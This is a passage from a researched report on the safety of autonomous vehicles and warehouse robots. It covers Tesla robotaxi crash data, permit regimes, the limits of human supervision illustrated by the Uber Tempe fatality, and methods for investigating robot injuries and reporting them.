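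Outsiders can add evidence too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. In October, the agency opened a file on the petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles. The petition lists no crashes and relies on three video links, so the agency would not have found this possible problem by reviewing crash reports alone. NHTSA has not decided whether the claim is right.

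### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that the service had about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Tesla had moved this person from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, which put the cars in a higher category of automation with new crash-reporting duties, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*.

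Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes by mid-January 2026. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) gives an estimate of 800,000 miles driven in that period by fewer than 50 vehicles. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January, according to Motorhead's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), which is critical of the company.

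The fleet then grew quickly. On 22 July Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later the claimed total was 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By October Texas had authorised 811 Tesla driverless vehicles, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal data through September.

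| Period | Monitor on board | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | About 800,000 | 14 | 17.5 |
| 22 January to September 2026 | No | Almost 2 million | 24 | 12 |

On these figures, the crash rate was 31% lower without monitors. But the counts are small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 65% lower to 33% higher, so chance alone could explain it.

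More data wouldn't make the comparison valid. The crash reports leave out every crash that a monitor prevented, so the first rate measures the software and a person together. Conditions also changed as Tesla added five cities, a new vehicle and longer hours, and about a third of the driverless miles up to mid-October were outside Austin.

The two periods also overlap. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors on board, five more than Tesla had reported by mid-January. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that one Cybercab had a monitor on board when it drove into a flooded pothole in August 2026. Tesla's published mileage leaves out monitored miles, so outsiders can't calculate a current crash rate for those trips.

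People still drove the cars at times after January. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counts, and three of those five happened after Tesla began removing monitors.

For most of the first period, outsiders couldn't tell what had happened in the crashes. Tesla redacted every description as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla also took five months to update a July 2025 report to show that the crash had put someone in hospital. The robotaxi descriptions later became public, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, but those for four crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers remain secret.

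The figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison, so they don't show whether removing the monitors was safe.

The robotaxis' driverless crash rate seems to have fallen. They had nine crashes in roughly 475,000 miles through July, or about 19 per million miles, and 15 in roughly 1.5 million miles in August and September, or about 10 per million. Motorhead argues that the cars are getting worse because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster than crashes did. Late reports could still change the figures for the most recent months.

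Tesla reports that its robotaxis had covered 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October without injuring anyone. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It excludes a case in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. That exclusion is defensible if the purpose is to count injuries the robotaxis caused.

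Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate uses the same definition of an injury crash, the result is impressive, because a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a clean record. The record is almost no evidence of safety around pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit 0.52 of them, so a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had a 59% chance of hitting none.

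Only 113,000 of the miles were driven in rain. The upper bound on the injury rate in rain is about 27 per million miles, nine times Tesla's estimate for human drivers. Tesla would need to know more about the injury risk in rain before it expands into worse weather.

In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out that the company didn't say whether this includes supervised driving. Without that detail, the new total can't be used to update any of these calculations.

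### How fast to expand

Expanding in stages lets a company find problems it missed on the test track. Tesla's early stages also limited the possible harm, since a crash at walking pace usually causes only minor damage. Its robotaxis had a median speed of 1 mile per hour just before the 43 crashes and a maximum of 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

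Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths. By Waymo's figures, keeping its robotaxis off the road could have led to up to about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death, depending on how many of the robotaxis' miles people would have driven instead. In most scenarios in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

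This argument assumes that the cars are already safer, which a new stage is supposed to test. Waymo's record can't show that Tesla's are. In the warehouse, delay probably reduces the owner's productivity somewhat but leads to no deaths, unless the robots replace more dangerous forklifts.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to treat a stage as a formality. Tesla's profit fell by 43% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). That October, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles but acknowledged that the main obstacles were still technological. Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin for one week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), although Waymo was still driving seven times as many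 miles nationally.

When executives promise the next launch before the current stage has ended, their staff have a strong reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass. But a public target doesn't prove that the stage has no real criteria. Musk promised in July 2025 that owners would have unsupervised driving in some areas by the end of the year. Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027, so something other than the promised schedule is delaying that step.

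A regulator or the owner's safety manager can check whether the criteria for each stage were dated before the results, and whether the company has ever failed or extended one of its own stages.

### Permits and modified machines

California law requires companies to introduce self-driving cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Each permit covers stated operating conditions, and a company must seek approval again to widen them. The state can also withdraw or narrow its permission, as it did when it suspended Cruise's permits and later banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

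Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit, while Tesla has logged 562 miles since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Tesla still keeps a human driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Clubic attributes to the company's reluctance to share its data with California regulators. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. California's stricter permit system does not protect people in those states.

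In 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles before a car moves from one stage to the next, though the final rules may set a different number. Such a minimum would prevent a company from skipping a stage but would provide little evidence about injury risk. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

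Federal law has no comparable stages. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no advance approval. Hours after the Cybercab's first paid rides, NHTSA began asking how Tesla had certified a car without a steering wheel.

The **EU Machinery Regulation**, 2023/1230, replaces the existing machinery directive from 20 January 2027 (some older guides give 14 January). It covers industrial robots and driverless warehouse trucks, but not robotaxis. A physical or digital change can be a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for whatever the change affects.

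If the maker of the warehouse robots designed them for up to 2.0 metres per second, raising the limit to that speed is not a substantial modification. If a technician overrides a fixed limit of 1.5 metres per second and then has to add a protective device and rework the safety controls, the change probably is substantial. Moving the robots to the loading bay or removing a supervisor doesn't alter the machine, so the definition seems to miss these two common forms of autonomy creep. The owner would still have to assess both under EU workplace-safety law.

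The Regulation also covers machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour can foreseeably evolve, and the robot must stay within its defined task and movement space. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term includes a model that stopped learning before the sale. A learned route planner that performs no safety function doesn't need the independent assessment, even if an update gives it much more authority.

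## Keeping human supervision effective after long reliable operation

If a robot's own safeguards might miss something, its owner can pay a person to watch it. This works best with a robot that often goes wrong, because a supervisor who has to step in ten times a day stays alert and gets plenty of practice. If the robot needs help only once a year, the supervisor spends nearly every hour watching a machine that works properly, and may be looking elsewhere when it fails.

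### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when most automation was still in process plants, such as chemical works. She observed that engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it, and automation makes both harder.

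Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone who has only watched for months may repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect, without knowing whether strange readings come from the fault or from the corrections. An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to find out, but a person who must act within seconds has no time for that.

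Watching is also hard to sustain. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, volunteers who watched a pointer for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour, though they still caught most. Bainbridge overstates this a little when she cites the experiments and concludes that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She adds that operators won't monitor equipment effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

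Psychologists call it *automation complacency* when people pay too little attention to an automatic system, typically because it rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 in a simulated cockpit, where volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the gauges for faults. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the faults it missed than those whose system alternated between good and poor reliability. But when checking the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught the missed faults very efficiently.

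Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later experiments and similarly concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Giving a bored supervisor paperwork may therefore make matters worse, because most people will attend to paperwork with a deadline rather than watch a robot that fails once a year.

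The driving-simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that higher trust in the automation was associated with less attention to monitoring it. Trusting a reliable machine is reasonable, but a supervisor who has learned to trust it in clear air may trust it just as much when dust degrades its sensing.

### How many seconds a person needs

*Takeover time* is the time between a request to take over and the person's first deliberate use of the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on it. In one collection of 520 cases, the studies' mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, probably because the drivers were trained testers who expected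 trouble.

The surroundings can affect how quickly a driver takes over from automation more than what the driver was doing. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds.

At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), a car travels 60 metres while a person spends 3 seconds taking over. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs another 29 metres to stop.

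| Time to take over | Distance before braking | Latest useful alarm, before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | 23 m | 2.6 s |
| 2.72 s | 54 m | 4.1 s |
| 3 s | 60 m | 4.4 s |
| 10 s | 200 m | 11.4 s |

The last column gives the latest alarm that still lets the car stop in time. An alarm 1 second before impact is too late for any of these drivers to start braking. An alarm 4 seconds before impact would at least cut the collision speed from 20 to about 11 metres per second.

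Takeover time designed for the average driver would be too short for many people, because some take far longer than average. Giving everyone 20 seconds isn't a good solution either, because Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when drivers get far more time than they need, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, but say this approach needs more research.

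Most of these experiments start with an alarm, whereas drivers on real roads often have to notice the problem themselves. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people supervising driver-assistance systems on public roads, some in their own cars. They analysed 6,206 in which the car was only keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged.

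The danger often continued to grow after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Braking takes time to work, so the drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, but the danger isn't over when they first touch the pedal. The data also can't show how often supervision fails, because they include only takeovers and so leave out drivers who never noticed a hazard and never took over.

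### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as an automated vehicle hit and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

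| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
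| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path, and the software holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time as she walked steadily across the road. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and registered her as a new object. It also could not treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as someone intending to cross.

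Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. In an emergency, the software waited a second to check the hazard or let the operator act, but it didn't alert the operator that it was waiting. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car merely began to slow down and sounded an alarm. In Tempe, the alarm sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

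The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a test-track reconstruction by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also stopped or slowed down a lot.

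Phone records show that a television programme was streaming to the operator's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds without incident. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

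The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the whole fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even if nobody had died in all that driving, that mileage couldn't rule out a death rate almost 500 times that of human drivers. The operator's own record was also weak evidence. Nobody had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017, but investigators found no sign that managers had ever watched her on the camera facing the driver's seat. Managers seldom watched any operator unless a colleague had complained, yet they had caught 18 operators using phones in under a year.

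Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat of Uber's self-driving cars and recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made recording easier, and reassigned the second employee to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that the change removed someone who could spot a hazard and remind the driver of her duties, and gave the driver an extra task. The death comes close to the late-failure pattern because the supervision had changed recently, while the software's faults were old.

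The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### The criminal case

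The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. In the separate criminal case, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charges against Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide.

Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the tablet, but it recorded no input from her at the time. The camera didn't show what she was looking at. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea meant that no jury decided between these accounts or heard evidence on whether one person could reasonably do the job Uber had designed.

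### People who rely on the robot to stop

Workers and passers-by also come to trust a robot that operates safely. If a warehouse worker steps in front of a robot ten times a day for a year and it stops all 2,500 times, she will understandably expect it to stop every time. By the rule of three, her experience is still consistent with a failure rate as high as one in about 830. If only about 50 of those stops happened in dust, the failure rate in dust could be as high as 6%.

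Her habits can also make a new speed dangerous. At 1.5 metres per second the robot can stop within 2 metres, so she has learned that it is safe to step out that far ahead of it. At 2.0 metres per second it would hit her, even in clear air with a perfect scanner. Before changing the speed, the owner should check the logs to see how close to the robots people step out. If many do so within the 2.6 metres that the faster robots need to stop, he needs barriers at those places, because a notice may not change habits formed over a year.

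The same could happen on public roads. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, used a game-theory model to predict that pedestrians would cross more freely in front of automated cars because they could count on the cars to yield. The Tempe case doesn't test this prediction, because the NTSB couldn't tell whether Herzberg misjudged the car's approach or assumed that it would brake.

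Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, and this would help bystanders as well as operators. A warehouse robot could flash a light when dust has shortened its sensors' range, so that people know they can't rely on it to stop as usual. But if the robot fails to detect the dust, people may assume it can detect them because the light is off.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

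For emergencies that develop within seconds, the best-supported remedy is a design that doesn't need a person to rescue it. Bainbridge argued that such emergencies require a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable. The tests of Volvo's emergency braking support her argument in the Tempe case. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let its software brake hard to reduce an impact. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, where false alarms may be less of a problem.

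**Attention monitoring** can catch a habit of looking away before it leads to a crash. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. With a three-second limit, the operator's final glance away would have set off an alert 3 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake, which would be too little for many people. But a 26.5-second glance 23 minutes earlier would have triggered a report, and someone could have called her in. These cameras can't detect when an operator is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

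**Planted test events** are meant to show supervisors hazards more often. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Many airports use software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners more to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the automation fail more often, because operators then stop trusting it. The owner can avoid this loss of trust by inserting a recorded hazard into a remote supervisor's video while the robot carries on normally. This is much harder to do safely for a supervisor who watches through a windscreen.

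The vigilance experiments support **shorter shifts**, although a break wouldn't necessarily have helped in Tempe. Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to four and a half hours without a break, but the Tempe operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and had been looking down throughout the trip. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, handing the monitoring task back to volunteers for ten minutes made them better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. This evidence comes from simulated cockpits and may not fully apply to a warehouse.

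**Limits on robots per supervisor** prevent calls for help from piling up. If each robot calls once every five hours, at random, and each call takes three minutes, a supervisor with 10 robots is busy 10% of the time. With all 50 robots, the supervisor is busy 50% of the time, so half of the calls have to wait. Calls can also come in bursts that these averages don't show. If a cloud of dust makes five robots call at once, the last one waits 12 minutes.

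A robot can safely wait for help if it is standing still with its load secured. The owner should therefore limit the number of robots per supervisor according to how long each can safely wait when several need help, rather than how busy the supervisor is on an ordinary day. In 2023, Cruise said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that each car received help 2–4% of the time. With 20 cars at 3%, the assistant would be busy 60% of the time. That ratio can work for cars that stop and request guidance, but when an emergency leaves too little time to react, no ratio is low enough, even the one supervisor per car that Uber had.

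### Does supervision prevent injuries or move the blame?

Crash reports leave out successful interventions, as they do for Tesla's monitored robotaxis. The drivers in Wang and Zhou's data intervened thousands of times, often while closing on another vehicle, and some of those interventions probably prevented injuries. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The software wasn't designed to expect such crossings, so the operators may well deserve much of the credit for the good safety record over those 50,000 trips. If so, Uber weakened the part of the system responsible for that record when it removed the second operator.

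A company can keep a human supervisor mainly as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) points out that drivers remain legally accountable while partial automation can erode their sense of responsibility for what the car does. The paper proposes testing this with silent failures, in which the car steers towards another vehicle without warning.

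The Tempe case supports both arguments. The operator, the only party convicted, broke a clear rule, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had time to act. But Uber relied on people to stay attentive through long, uneventful drives, which the NTSB says people do very badly, and Uber rarely checked that they were doing so.

Supervision protects people only if the supervisor has time to act. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in the 3 seconds a person takes to react, but its scanner detects people at only 4 metres. A supervisor who waits for the robot's alarm therefore can't stop it in time to protect someone in its path, and the owner shouldn't list the stop button as protection against that accident. The supervisor can still notice dust building up in the loading bay and keep the robots out, or refuse to restart a robot that has stopped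 for no clear reason. The supervisor has minutes to make these decisions, but this works only if they have the authority to make them and aren't penalised for the resulting late deliveries.

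## Investigating an injury and deciding on return to service

Suppose one of the warehouse's ten faster robots breaks a loader's ankle. On a busy evening, the dispatch software sends the robot into the loading bay at 2.0 metres per second, because an update two days earlier deleted the rule that kept fast robots out. The air is clear, but dust on the scanner's window has cut its range from 4 metres to 2.2. The scanner issued a dirt warning three hours earlier, and a shift worker cleared it. The loader is standing with her back to the robot, reading a label.

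When a robot hits someone, the owner at first knows only that it happened. What people do in the next hour largely determines whether the owner learns how and why.

### The order of work

Once someone is looking after the loader, the investigation goes like this:

1. Stop every robot that might share the fault. All 50 have the same model of scanner and the same software, so at first they all stop. The owner can restart some of them once he has ruled out the causes they share.
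2. Preserve the evidence before anyone restarts, cleans or updates a robot. A restart can erase memory and reset a drifting clock, and a wipe with a sleeve removes the dirt from the window. Somebody should copy the logs, write down the software versions, switch off automatic updates and pack the scanner away untouched.
3. Rebuild the timeline. The robot, the dispatch server and the security cameras may keep slightly different time, so investigators need an event that appears in all three, such as the impact, to line them up.
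4. Test the possible causes.
5. Fix what the tests identify.
6. Repeat the event with the fix in place.
7. Decide whether the robots return to service, and under what limits.

Preserving the data is urgent because recorders overwrite it. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), which proposes how to investigate accidents with robots that work among people.

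Investigators can use a robot's log to rule out a plausible but wrong explanation of an accident. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident in which a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton drops a box on his own face. In the script, he has just quarrelled with a colleague, and his manager thinks he was too upset to control the machine. Two investigators who hadn't seen the script found that every value in the log fell to zero at the time of the accident, so the exoskeleton had lost power. They couldn't tell whether he had pushed his colleague during the quarrel, because a real fault that day had stopped the muscle-sensor readings from being logged.

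A dirty scanner window is much harder to spot in a log, though, than a total loss of power, which is about the easiest fault to find.

### The minimum record

A later analyst needs six kinds of facts to recognise a late failure:

| Fact | In the loading-bay collision |
|---|---|
| Hours in service, in total and in these conditions | 6,000 hours without an injury, 3 of them in the bay |
| Sensor condition | Window dirty, range 2.2 m, last cleaned five weeks earlier |
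| Recent changes | Higher speed for seven weeks, new dispatch software for two days, new battery that morning |
| Autonomy setting | Up to 2.0 m/s, nobody supervising the bay |
| Alarms | Window warning three hours before impact |
| Supervisor actions | Warning cleared after two minutes, window not cleaned |

The operating hours show how long the robot had worked without injuring anyone. The sensor's condition, the recent changes and the autonomy setting show what was different that evening. The alarms and people's responses show when someone could have intervened. The short descriptions in workplace injury records seldom include any of these facts.

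A recorder on the robot can supply some of the facts an investigation needs. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for such a recorder. It stores sensor readings, movements and control decisions for use after near misses as well as accidents. The cleaning dates and the reason for the higher speed limit still have to come from the company's files.

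The recorder must also sample often enough. The one in the staged accident saved 12 values once a second. At that rate, a robot driving at 2.0 metres per second covers 2 metres between records, nearly as far as this scanner could detect the loader. Ten records a second would reduce the gap to 20 centimetres.

### Replaying the collision with one factor restored

To find out whether a factor caused an injury, investigators can replay the event with only that factor restored to its earlier state. If the injury no longer happens, the factor was a cause. This *counterfactual test* is part of why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and others developed and Winfield and colleagues recommend for robot accidents. Investigators start from the injury, keep asking why it happened, and draw a graph of the answers. The graph includes things that should have happened but didn't, such as cleaning the window.

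For this collision, the stopping calculation is enough for a first replay. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s².

| Restored factor | Range | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 m | 2.0 m/s | Hits the loader at 0.9 m/s |
| Clean window | 4 m | 2.0 m/s | Stops 1.4 m short |
| Old speed | 2.2 m | 1.5 m/s | Stops 0.6 m short |
| Old battery | 2.2 m | 2.0 m/s | Hits the loader at 0.9 m/s |

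The battery was the most recent change, but it made no difference. The dirt and the speed were both causes, since the loader would have been unhurt if either had been absent. The dispatch update was also a cause, because the old rule would have kept the robot out of the bay.

A report that names only a "dirty sensor" leaves out the other half of the cause, the robots' speed. It would probably lead to a cleaning schedule, and the robots would keep driving at a speed that uses up 2.6 metres of the scanner's 4-metre range. A robot could then injure someone else the next time something, such as a cloud of dust, shortens that range.

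Restoring one factor at a time can miss real causes. Suppose the robot also had worn brakes that slowed it at only 0.5 m/s². With a clean window and worn brakes, it would need 4.6 metres to stop but have only 4. With a dirty window and good brakes, it would need 2.6 metres but have only 2.2. It would hit her in both cases, so neither fault would seem to matter, yet with both fixed it would stop 1.4 metres short of her. Investigators should therefore also restore factors in pairs.

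NHTSA is asking for a test of this kind in its Tesla investigation. For each crash, it wants Tesla to assess whether direct photon counting would have improved detection and the car's response, and to provide the logs, the video and the software's planned path. Tesla has an interest in the answer, so the underlying data matter more than its assessment.

### What a replay can't settle

A replay is less certain than the table suggests, because the log holds only what the dirty scanner measured. To estimate what a clean scanner would have measured, investigators have to simulate the scan or repeat the event with a dummy and a clean scanner.

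Once the replayed robot behaves differently, the recording also can't show what would have happened next. If the robot brakes earlier, the loader might hear it and step out of the way, or turn and step into its path. With a learned model, the same input may produce different movements, so investigators need many runs. If the robot hits the dummy in 14 of 20 runs with a dirty camera and in 3 of 20 with a clean one, the dirt made the collision much more likely, but nobody can be sure that a clean camera would have prevented this one.

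Some conclusions depend on a number that nobody measured. The old speed would have prevented the collision only if the scanner's range was at least 1.58 metres. If the investigators know only that the range was between 1.4 and 2.4 metres, they can't be certain that the higher speed was a cause.

### The pull towards the last person involved

The shift worker who cleared the warning is the easiest person to blame, and he is a cause of the injury by the counterfactual test, because the robot would have stopped if he had cleaned the window. The speed and the dispatch update are equally causes by that test, which doesn't rank them. It also helps to ask whether another worker would have done the same. If the fleet produces 30 window warnings a shift and nobody has time to clean 30 windows, replacing him won't prevent the next injury.

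Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would have made no difference because it sent its signal through the same faulty home hub as everything else. Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, and the cleaner had used it because the retirement complex told her to.

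Real investigations can also focus on the worker. After the driverless forklift killed a man at the water-bottling company, Washington State investigators advised employers to write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their procedures, train workers in them, and check that workers follow them every time. This is reasonable advice for employers, who can't redesign a forklift. But none of the three recommendations that Schoonover and colleagues list would remove the automatic restart or the blind spot under the forks, so the next person who forgets to press the emergency stop would face the same danger.

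Airlines and hospitals often keep safety investigators separate from managers who discipline staff, so that people will speak openly. A shift worker is unlikely to admit that he clears warnings without looking if he could be fired for it. A separate inquiry can decide whether the loader is owed compensation and whether anyone broke the law.

### Who must be told, and how fast

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, sets the main reporting duty for automated vehicles in the United States. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a system switching off just before impact doesn't exempt a crash from reporting. The other duties in the table apply to employers, makers of medical devices and, in future, makers of certain AI systems in the EU.

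| Duty | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Vehicle and equipment companies named in the order | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days after learning of it |
| OSHA severe injury reports | Employers | An employee's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
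| FDA device reports | Makers of medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

For fully self-driving vehicles, the NHTSA order also sets a five-day reporting deadline for crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and a monthly deadline for many less serious crashes. Hospitals must separately report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, generally within 10 working days.

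The European duty has not started in practice. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). By mid-2026, the European Commission had not published its final guidance on reporting incidents.

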